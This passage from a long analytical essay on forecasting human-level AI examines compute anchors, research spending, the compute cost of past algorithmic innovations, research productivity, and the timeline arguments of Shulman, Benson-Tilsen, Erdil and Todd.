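He also argues that one of her anchors is already ruled out, because METR's results show that models can do tasks lasting longer than seconds, and they are not yet human-level. But METR's horizon measures the length of tasks models can do, while Cotra's H is the wait for feedback during training, and language models get most of their feedback token by token. Models trained largely on such quick feedback can now work for hours. This is encouraging for premise 4, because long waits for feedback are why her higher estimates require so much compute.

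Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that the compute needed to build a mind depends on what the builders know, so facts about biology can't determine it. A modern chess program, for example, needs far less hardware than Deep Blue did. Cotra had tried to account for this with an allowance for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky expected a change of approach too large to model as a steady rate of improvement.

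Alexander concludes that no such change has come. He sees only two bends in the trends, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and one in 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. He does accept Yudkowsky's other point, that if the existing approach would succeed only in the 2050s, people would look for a better one in the meantime, so the forecast was probably too late in either case.

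If methods have improved threefold every year since 2020, the largest training run of 2026 is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra's middle estimate is still some 70,000 times larger, so people who trust her distribution should not be surprised that human-level AI has not arrived. But Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to a component nobody has designed, because the threefold rate measures improvement in existing methods, not how much compute a new one would need.

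### If the compute is already there

Someone replied to Dirichlet-to-Neumann's comment that the thought assessor had not appeared yet, which was "pretty strong evidence the other way". That is a good answer only if there has been enough compute for a thought assessor to appear.

Suppose there has. Then the argument from the transformer predicts that somebody should find the component soon after the hardware became good enough, and every year without it makes a short lag less likely. Imagine two possibilities that seem equally probable at first. In one, researchers have a rate of discovery of 0.3 a year, which means an average wait of about three years. In the other the rate is 0.05, and the average wait is twenty. At a constant rate r, the chance of finding nothing for t years is e^(−rt), so after four years

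P(fast) = e^(−1.2) ÷ (e^(−1.2) + e^(−0.2)) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.82) ≈ 27%.

The four years roughly match the time since OpenAI trained GPT-4. Each further year without success multiplies the odds on the faster rate by 0.78. The chance of a discovery in the next ten years falls from 67 per cent to 54, a smaller drop than the one from 50 to 27 per cent, because even a search at the slower rate may succeed. The calculation treats all years alike, but far more people were working on the problem in 2026 than in 2022, so the early years should count for less.

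If there has not yet been enough compute, the failure so far is no evidence against a short lag, but the date depends on an unknown threshold. If that threshold were equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between 10²⁷ and 10³⁵ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute would have a one-in-eight chance of passing it. Nesov's $150 billion system would be a little more than one tenfold increase beyond the runs of 2026, and the next might cost over a trillion dollars unless chips became much cheaper, so premise 4 would hold only if the threshold were low.

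An optimist can avoid both problems by saying that the component has already arrived and nobody has recognised it. The transformer's importance was not obvious until GPT-3, and a component found in 2024 or 2025 might look equally modest now. The obvious candidate is training models to reason, which taught them to check their conclusions and start again. That is much of what Harth wanted from a thought assessor. The figure of at least 16 hours with written reasoning is more than 300 times the three minutes without it, although the two studies did not use the same tasks.

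If reasoning models count as the component, the result reverses. A discovery in 2024, two years after the compute for it became available, is about 3.6 times as likely at the faster rate as at the slower one, which raises the chance of the faster rate from 50 per cent to 78. The same evidence can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on what counts as a thought assessor. Harth does not count reasoning models, which he regards as generators that repeatedly read their own output. He would presumably say the same of their successors unless they passed his test on non-formal topics.

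Counting them also creates a problem for the optimist. If the thought assessor arrived in 2024 and human-level AI did not follow, then either another component is still missing, and we don't know how long it will take to develop, or the thought assessor needs more compute, and we don't know how much.

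## Can money buy the missing idea?

AI companies have more money than the field has ever had, but they spend most of it building and running systems they already know how to make. According to premise 5, money would also shorten the search for a method that nobody has yet. The evidence for this is mixed. Past methods came from experiments so cheap that a lack of money probably isn't delaying the next one, and large programmes with a named goal have done best when scientists already knew the principle. Money may help more by paying for large-scale tests of unproven ideas and, lately, for AI systems that do some of the research.

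### Where the money goes

AnthonyC correctly expected much of the money to go into physical infrastructure. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital spending on AI, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, was approaching $1 trillion a year. The companies that build the leading models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so much of this spending doesn't reach anyone looking for a new method.

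A laboratory that wants a new method needs researchers, computing power for experiments, and enough time to try ideas that fail. Computing power for larger training runs helps less, because a larger run mainly produces a better version of a design the laboratory already has.

OpenAI is the company whose spending outsiders know best. Epoch AI estimated, from figures OpenAI gave investors in 2024, that the company spent $5 billion that year on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, tests of new ideas, unreleased models, and synthetic data (text that AI systems write to train other AI systems). Outsiders don't know how much of this went to looking for new designs and how much to checking the next model's settings.

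Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these disclosures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final training runs took about 23 per cent of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, though the estimates are rough. If copying is cheap, a company that pays for a long search may have to share the benefit with its rivals, which is a reason to spend the money on something safer.

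OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple the 2025 total, implying that it spent about $17 billion in 2025. Spending on research and development compute nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but its share of OpenAI's compute spending fell from almost three-quarters to about half.

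Much less is known about spending on people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that the staff of leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. The hiring that AnthonyC predicted is therefore under way, although nobody has counted how many of the new staff work on anything like a thought assessor.

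### How much compute a discovery takes

Ilya Sutskever thinks finding a new idea takes little hardware. He told Patel in November 2025 that AlexNet "was built on two GPUs" and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. Vaswani and colleagues used only eight, which strengthens his argument, and those eight together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of a single H100.

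Sutskever says researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough compute to demonstrate them on a very small scale, which convinced nobody. Compute is now so plentiful that he doubts anyone needs much more of it to prove an idea, and he sees "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

Two famous examples could be exceptions. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whether or not other researchers cited them often. For each method, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the hardware.

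The last column of this table converts some of his estimates into dollars, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 30 per cent of its peak speed.

| Method | Year | FLOP in the published experiments | Cost on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into pieces | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | $17 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $74 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,200 |
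| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $190,000 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $220,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which guesses several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $710,000 |

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no calculation to develop. Most of these were ways of splitting the same arithmetic across many chips, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One team tested its method on chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

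Barnett found that the compute behind the other methods grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar bought grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 took over 1,000 times as much compute as the transformer paper. If the trend continued, a typical new method in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP.

He asked whether governments could slow AI by limiting compute, and concluded that limits alone probably would not slow it dramatically. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the methods.

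The experiments for all 36 methods used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. At the prices in the table, they would cost about $3 million. These figures leave out the inventors' unpublished failed experiments, earlier researchers' work, later tests on larger models, and whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. But even if 99 out of every 100 experiments had failed, the total cost would be about $300 million, a small part of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

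The rising trend doesn't prove that ideas now need more compute. Researchers tend to use the chips they have, and Barnett points out that they could probably have managed with less.

If a few GPUs are enough to find the missing component, thousands of university groups and small companies can look for it, and success does not depend on the judgement of a few executives. That supports the argument from the transformer, but two other points weaken it. A researcher who already has enough GPUs to test an idea gains little from a hundred times as many. The experiments were also affordable before the boom, so if human-level AI needed only a cheap discovery, people have already had years to make it.

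Patel questioned Sutskever's history, saying that the transformer did not become famous straight away and that people came to rely on it because it kept working as they tried it with more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a lab with 50 ideas would know which was the next transformer. At the prices above, training one model with as much compute as GPT-3 costs about $560,000, so trying all 50 ideas would cost $28 million. Trying them all at the scale of GPT-4 would cost nearly $2 billion. Large budgets should therefore help most with recognising a method whose advantage shows only at large scale, which may be very expensive even if the method was cheap to invent.

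Money can also change what people look for. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which researchers know exactly which design would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use it. They suggest that we don't live in that world partly because nobody has had an incentive to look for a design they couldn't use. If so, inventions would tend to arrive together with the compute they need, even if a lack of compute was never what made them hard to find. This supports premise 3, because researchers now have a strong incentive to look for methods that need enormous computers.

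### Chips and researchers together

Economists have tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is well above 1, a company can rely mostly on whichever input is cheaper.

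When they counted compute in the ordinary way, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so more researchers could largely replace missing chips. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead counted how many experiments a company could afford at the scale of the leading models. By that measure, more researchers could do little to replace missing chips. The estimates differ because compute gets cheaper relative to wages, while each experiment at the leading scale gets more expensive as the leading models grow.

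Whitfill and Wu, in a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, call these findings inconclusive. For a missing component, the answer probably depends on how large an experiment has to be to produce useful results. Hiring more researchers helps if small experiments are enough, but if only large ones are, the new researchers will spend their time waiting for chips.

Some forecasts assume that chips are what matters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats research compute as the only input to better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizons. Adding human researchers to the model reduces the slowdown only a little, to about 45 per cent. This conclusion is very different from Barnett's, but it follows from how the model treats compute, not from observation.

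### Whether more researchers find more

In other fields, each researcher has contributed less and less to the rate of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is what a field spends on research divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. It shows how many such workers the field could have hired with that money.

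Their best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 per cent a year. If we count the research effort of 1971 as 1, productivity that year was 35 ÷ 1 = 35. By 2014 the growth rate was much the same but the effort had increased 18-fold, so productivity was 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9. In the 2017 version of the study, Bloom and colleagues tried other ways of deciding which companies' research to count, and the fall in productivity for the industry as a whole ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold.

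The same thing happened in farming, medicine and the American economy overall, with a few exceptions. Cotton research, for example, became slightly more productive if work on pests and weeds is included. New drugs are perhaps the closest comparison with a missing component, because each is a separate discovery and Bloom and colleagues counted them. From 1970 to 2014 the effective number of researchers rose about ninefold, while the number of new drugs per researcher fell to about a fifth.

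Most of Bloom and colleagues' results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistors on a chip added 2,300 in 1971 and billions in 2014, so measured by the number of transistors added, researchers became far more productive. They accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title for their paper. A missing component is a single discovery, and a falling rate of percentage growth is weak evidence of how long one discovery takes.

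It does bear on the steady progress Manheim relied on. Cunningham and colleagues assume, from rough estimates, that better algorithms make AI training about three times as efficient each year, and that research effort, including staff and chips, also triples each year. By Bloom's measure, productivity in AI research would then be falling by two-thirds a year, far faster than it did in the chip industry. AI companies have kept up the pace by tripling their effort each year. If their funding levelled off, we should expect progress in algorithms to slow.

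More people also duplicate one another's work. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues tried a version in which the output of research grows with the ¾ power of the number of researchers, so that ten times as many produce 5.6 times as much. Some steps also have to happen in order. Suppose the missing component needs 3 years of consecutive steps, each depending on the last, and 12 years of searching at today's level of effort. Multiplying the effort by N would give a lag of

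L = 3 + 12 ÷ N^¾ years.

L falls from 15 years to about 5 with ten times the effort, and to 3.4 with a hundred times. The second tenfold increase in funding therefore helps far less than the first, and no amount of money brings L below three years.

The benefit is smaller still if everyone tries the same thing, because ten companies that all train larger transformers are closer to one search than to ten. Sutskever complained to Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving companies to copy one another.

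### Programmes with a named goal

Governments have several times given scientists a large budget and a specific goal. The costs below are in the money of the time.

| Programme | Cost | Goal | Outcome | Principle known at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | about $2 billion | An atomic bomb | Two working designs by summer 1945 | Yes |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | about $3 billion | The sequence of human DNA | Nearly complete, two years early | Yes |
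| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | about $400 million | Computers that reason and converse | Parallel computers that hardly anyone adopted | No |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1983–1993 | about $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | Better parallel computers and speech recognition | No |
| Human Brain Project, EU, 2013–2023 | about €600 million | A simulation of the human brain | Brain atlases and shared software | No |

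The Manhattan Project began less than four years after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. By then, physicists had worked out that a chain reaction might be possible and could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. More than four-fifths of the project's money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

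But the scientists at Los Alamos did have to invent something. In the summer of 1944 they learned that their simple design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. They turned to implosion, an idea the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had proposed the year before, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. They tested it successfully in July 1945. This is the best historical case for premise 5, because a large, well-funded group closed a known gap in a year. However, they could calculate what the explosion had to do and measure how close each trial came, which nobody can yet do for a thought assessor.

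The Human Genome Project needed cheaper methods more than new ones. Frederick Sanger had published a practical way to read DNA in 1977, and companies were selling machines that automated it before the project began. Reading a whole genome meant applying a known method to about three billion letters of DNA.

Japan's planners had no comparable method for making a computer reason. They chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows, and built special parallel computers to run it. Ordinary computers improved so fast that few customers wanted the special ones. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded several approaches, including a robot vehicle that could follow a road slowly but had trouble with shadows. Henry Markram, who first led the Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within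 ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists protested that the project's plan was too narrow, and the project changed direction.

Five chosen examples can't establish a rule, and the principle may not be the only reason some succeeded and others failed. The two computing programmes of the 1980s had machines millions of times too slow for today's methods, so defenders of the argument from the transformer can fairly blame the hardware. The Manhattan Project, at roughly $35 billion in today's money, also cost many times as much as any of the unsuccessful programmes. OpenAI alone plans to spend more than that on compute in 2026, and nobody has yet tried to solve an AI problem of this kind with so much money.

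Even so, the examples suggest how premise 5 might be wrong. Japan had a known gap and money to close it, but its planners had to choose an approach before anyone knew which would work. Neural networks eventually did much of what the planners wanted, but they were unfashionable at the time. Similarly, the money for Samuel Langley's expensive aeroplane went into the engine when control was the harder problem.

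### Companies founded to look for something new

Some investors are now paying specifically for new ideas. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025 without selling a product. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was reported to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that larger companies need most of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so their advantage in research compute is much smaller than it looks.

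The arithmetic supports him. At the prices used above, a third of $3 billion would rent enough H100s for about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is as much compute as Grok 4's training run used, and more than 300 times what the published experiments behind all 36 of Barnett's methods used. Safe Superintelligence could probably afford to discover something like the transformer many times over, though perhaps not to test dozens of candidates at the largest scale.

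Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. His approach has produced at least some published results. In June 2025, his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025. It has published research on training methods and sells a tool for adapting existing models, so it has worked more on improving the present approach than on replacing it.

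None of these companies has published a method that displaced the transformer, but all are too young for that to mean much. Older companies had mixed results. Numenta, founded in 2005, and Vicarious, founded in 2010, both tried to build AI on ideas from neuroscience, and neither changed how most people build it. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, also began as research laboratories with no product, and they produced AlphaGo and GPT-3, respectively. OpenAI built GPT-3 on the transformer, which Google had published for anyone to use.

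The transformer spread because people outside Google could read how it worked and try it at larger scales. Secrecy may now make that harder to repeat, since companies such as Sutskever's keep their ideas to themselves. A company that finds the missing component and tells nobody has to do all the testing with its own money.

### Paying AI systems to do the research

For most of history, people could hire researchers only as fast as universities trained them. Now a company can buy chips and run AI systems on them to do research work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

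The laboratories also report other gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

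These figures come from companies with an interest in them, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported smaller gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold, but these were also self-estimates. An earlier METR experiment found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much improvements in AI would have to increase research effort for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Making AI training three times as efficient raises a model's score by about 7 points. Tripling efficiency has taken three times the research effort, so a 7-point gain would have to triple research effort in turn. Each point would therefore have to increase research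 effort by about 15 per cent.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers no more productive at the start and four times as productive by the end, the gain per point was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research takes more than labour. The figures in METR's survey would give only 2 to 4 per cent. But the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

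Premise 5 requires much less than that. AI systems could shorten the search for a missing component even if progress never became self-sustaining, just as hiring more people could. It matters more which parts of the research they can do. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but the models often failed at complicated debugging.

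Optimisation can run into a limit quickly. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI systems cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by at most half until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, and to help less with new network designs, which are expensive to test.

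They also think AI systems might be much better at raising benchmark scores than at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. Those breakthroughs are close to what Sutskever and Harth say is missing. If AI systems lack the judgement that a thought assessor would provide, they may be poor at inventing one.

But a system could find a breakthrough without looking for one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying to improve a benchmark score might come across a way for models to learn from very few examples and update their own parameters while people use them. It would have found this form of continual learning by running an enormous number of cheap experiments. Somebody would still have to notice that it was more than another small improvement, and pay to test it at scale.

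## From the argument to a probability by date

People who look at the same record of compute and inventions expect human-level AI at dates from the late 2020s to the 2070s. They differ mostly over what to count. Some extend trends in what AI can do. Others count tenfold increases in compute, which favours dates before about 2030 because compute growth will probably slow after that. Others count the inventions still to come, which can support almost any date because nobody knows how many are missing.

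### Shulman's argument from inputs

In June 2023 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that each year now had an unusually high chance of bringing human-level AI. He cited Epoch AI's data on the compute used in machine learning, which had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth happened in the 58 years to 2010, and the rest in the next 13. If human-level AI needs some fixed but unknown amount of compute, the field is working through the possible amounts several times as fast as before.

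Shulman set rough limits on how much compute general intelligence could require. He thought nobody could build one with the compute of a fruit fly living for a minute. He also found it implausible that researchers would need as much as evolution used, since they can take simple shortcuts, such as not trying the same fatal mutation a billion times. In the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. By 2023 he expected growth in compute to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in roughly ten years, and therefore gave that period about half of his probability.

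A prior of this kind is log-uniform, which means that the requirement is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range. Let x be the logarithm (to base 10) of the compute in today's largest training runs, b the logarithm of the upper limit, and g the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains each year. Today's compute has not been enough, so the requirement lies between x and b, and the chance of reaching it within t years is

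P = gt ÷ (b − x).

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. The largest run of 2026 used perhaps 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so x is 27.3. With the whole of evolution as the upper limit, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, the chance within ten years is

P = (0.6 × 10) ÷ (41 − 27.3) ≈ 44 per cent,

which is close to Shulman's half. Each year contributes 4.4 percentage points. At the speed of the decades before 2010, each would contribute about 1.5.

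The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Effective compute, in the third row below, is compute multiplied by the savings from better methods. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

| Assumption | Orders of magnitude left | Covered in ten years | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows fourfold a year | 13.7 | 6.0 | 44% |
| The same, with shortcuts that make evolution a million times cheaper | 7.7 | 6.0 | 78% |
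| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | 10.8 | 10 | 92% |
| Training compute grows fourfold a year until 2030, then a third as fast | 13.7 | 3.6 | 26% |

All these figures assume that enough compute will produce human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that models anchored to the brain have "assumed rather than demonstrated" this link. It adds that nobody has systematically replicated the two best-known models, Cotra's and Tom Davidson's later one.

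The formula also sets L, the lag after feasibility, to zero. A constant lag would change the result only modestly. If every invention arrived exactly five years after the hardware for it, the absence of human-level AI in 2026 would rule out only requirements that the hardware of 2021 could meet, and the hardware of 2026 might already be enough. The chance of human-level AI within ten years would fall from 44 per cent to 36. A lag that had little to do with hardware, and could be five years or fifty, would weaken the argument more.

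### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, answered Shulman a month later in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He accepted the reasoning for a field that is scaling up everything it needs, but doubted that AI is one. He thinks AGI requires a set of significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability distributions or universal computation. Such ideas come from people who think originally about what intelligence is, and the number of these people has grown far less than compute has. Many new researchers think alike, or work on enlarging and applying existing methods. Many insights also depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers does little to speed up their discovery.

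He was equally doubtful about the upper limit. He expected a first attempt at simulating evolution to produce basically nothing, even though the method is supposed to require no new ideas. The researchers would then need either a more detailed simulation, which takes more compute, or a better understanding of what went wrong. Shortcuts that save compute might also remove the part of the search that mattered.

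Two of his other replies bear directly on Dirichlet-to-Neumann's comment. People often told him that AGI needs only one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. He answered that having some version of a thing is very different from having its most powerful version. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, but children's play is far richer, and researchers still can't build a system that plays as children do. Similarly, a company could announce a thought assessor that did little of what Harth had in mind.

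People also told him that with so many researchers trying to build AGI, somebody will do it unless something blocks them. He thought this was roughly true, but that it doesn't show how much the field already understands. Anyone who makes this argument is relying on other people to supply whatever is missing, and then treating the work as done.

He uses AGI to mean a system that affects the world as much as humanity does, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out. He gave AGI a 3–10 per cent chance of arriving within ten to fifteen years and another 40–45 per cent over the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075. He stressed that these were guesses and that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

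Benson-Tilsen returned to the question in 2025 with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029. He had argued that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school student and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn mostly from what people have written, so it would be quite natural for progress to stop somewhere in the human range. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

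Demski had a better argument, based on changes in how models are trained. In 2022 OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, and in 2024 it began rewarding models for reasoning that led to correct answers. A model that only predicts text can't be expected to do better than the people who wrote the text. Training on ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and using a program to check answers raises it further. Demski counted two big pivots in four years and asked what the next four might bring.

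An audience member compared this to whack-a-mole, because a new flaw might appear whenever researchers fixed one. Demski accepted the comparison, since AI companies can fail and try again as often as they like. They also don't need to fix every flaw, only enough for AI to speed up the research.

Demski's two pivots support premise 3 better than the transformer does alone, because they show companies repeatedly changing their methods when the old ones reached a limit. They don't show that the next limit will be as easy to pass. His estimate was also less firm than it appears, since he said his median was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo.

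### Erdil's case for later dates

Forecasters who count compute do not always arrive at early dates. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil said he expected AI that can do everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier.

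Besiroglu explained their reasoning. Over roughly ten years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained about three big abilities. It learned to play complex games, then to use language, and then perhaps to reason abstractly, write code and do mathematics. That is about one ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in compute. He thought AI might still be unable to stay coherent over long periods, act independently, or fully understand images and sound. But he expected that compute would need to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI produced a substantial share of the world's output.

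Suppose remote work requires two more abilities. If such abilities keep arriving every three years, AI will have both by 2031. If each instead requires three orders of magnitude more compute, the first 3.5 orders will take about six years at the recent rate of growth and the other 2.5 about twelve years at a third of that rate, which puts the date around 2043. We can't tell from the past decade which assumption is right, because compute grew as time passed.

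*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a disagreement between Matthew Barnett and Erdil. Barnett thought that once somebody found the right approach, perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning, the ability to act independently could come as quickly as game-playing and mathematics had. Erdil answered that the earlier breakthroughs had relied on growth in compute that may be impossible to sustain.

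Erdil has also argued from revenue. He estimated that the world's remote jobs pay about $20 trillion a year and used the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, as a measure of what AI is worth. If Nvidia's growth continued unchanged from 2025, its revenue would reach that sum in seven or eight years. But he expected the growth rate to fall by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubled. Internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold. He put the chance of automating all remote work within ten years at around 30 per cent.

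*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) reports growth of 106 per cent over the year to July 2026. At that rate, revenue would reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032. If the growth rate falls by 30 per cent at each doubling, as Erdil assumes, it would take until about 2041. Fast growth has therefore barely changed the simple extrapolation, and his date still depends on the assumed slowdown. It also depends on revenue being a good measure of ability, but AI might be able to do a job years before companies reorganise to use it.

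Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model downloaded a new game, with no guides to it in its training data, and played it to the end. GPT-6 Astra's game scores in 2026 are a step in that direction, although it was tested on much smaller games.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that compute and the research workforce can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030. He expected the leading companies to be able to afford training runs of about $10 billion by 2028. Another tenfold increase would mean spending hundreds of billions, and the one after that would mean trillions. AI chips were on course to use about 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40 per cent. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all the leading chips, could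 comfortably make five times as many for AI, but fifty times as many would be very hard. Capable researchers would run short too.

Spending has grown quickly since then. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so another tenfold increase would take close to a tenth of everything the world produces. Companies could still get more computing power for the same money as chips improve, but that growth is much slower.

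Todd concluded that by about 2028–2032, either AI will be good enough to help pay for and carry out its own improvement, or progress will slow. He considered the two about equally likely, though his estimate for the first varied from day to day between 30 and 80 per cent.

Nesov expects compute to grow about three times more slowly after 2028–2030. Better methods would also come more slowly after a short delay, because researchers need growing amounts of compute to find them. The last row of the log-uniform table uses his figure. Of its 26 per cent, nearly 18 points fall in the four years to 2030 and fewer than 9 in the six years after. The chance per year drops by two-thirds, which is why people who base their forecasts on compute put so much of their probability before 2030.

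The effect on long tasks could be larger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, to estimate the effect on METR's time horizon. Models that succeed half the time on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress would have to take place after the slowdown. The calculation assumes that AI research does not speed itself up without more compute. It also starts with horizons doubling every seven months, though they have recently been doubling faster.

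Benson-Tilsen's view leads to the opposite pattern. He has said he gives AGI a higher chance in 2037 than in 2027, partly because he thinks people are distracted now. If scaling stopped producing gains, some of them would turn to basic questions about intelligence. Sutskever's complaint that scaling had crowded out other ideas suggests the same. So a slowdown would make a discovery less likely if researchers find new methods mainly through larger experiments, but it could make one more likely if the money is keeping them from those basic questions.

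### How many transformers are left?

Some forecasters count breakthroughs instead of compute. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. A later LessWrong post asked which number it was, because the difference matters. If the number is zero, larger versions of today's systems will improve step by step until they can do everything. If it is one or more, the last idea could come suddenly, and the first system to use it would already have the enormous knowledge and speed of today's models.

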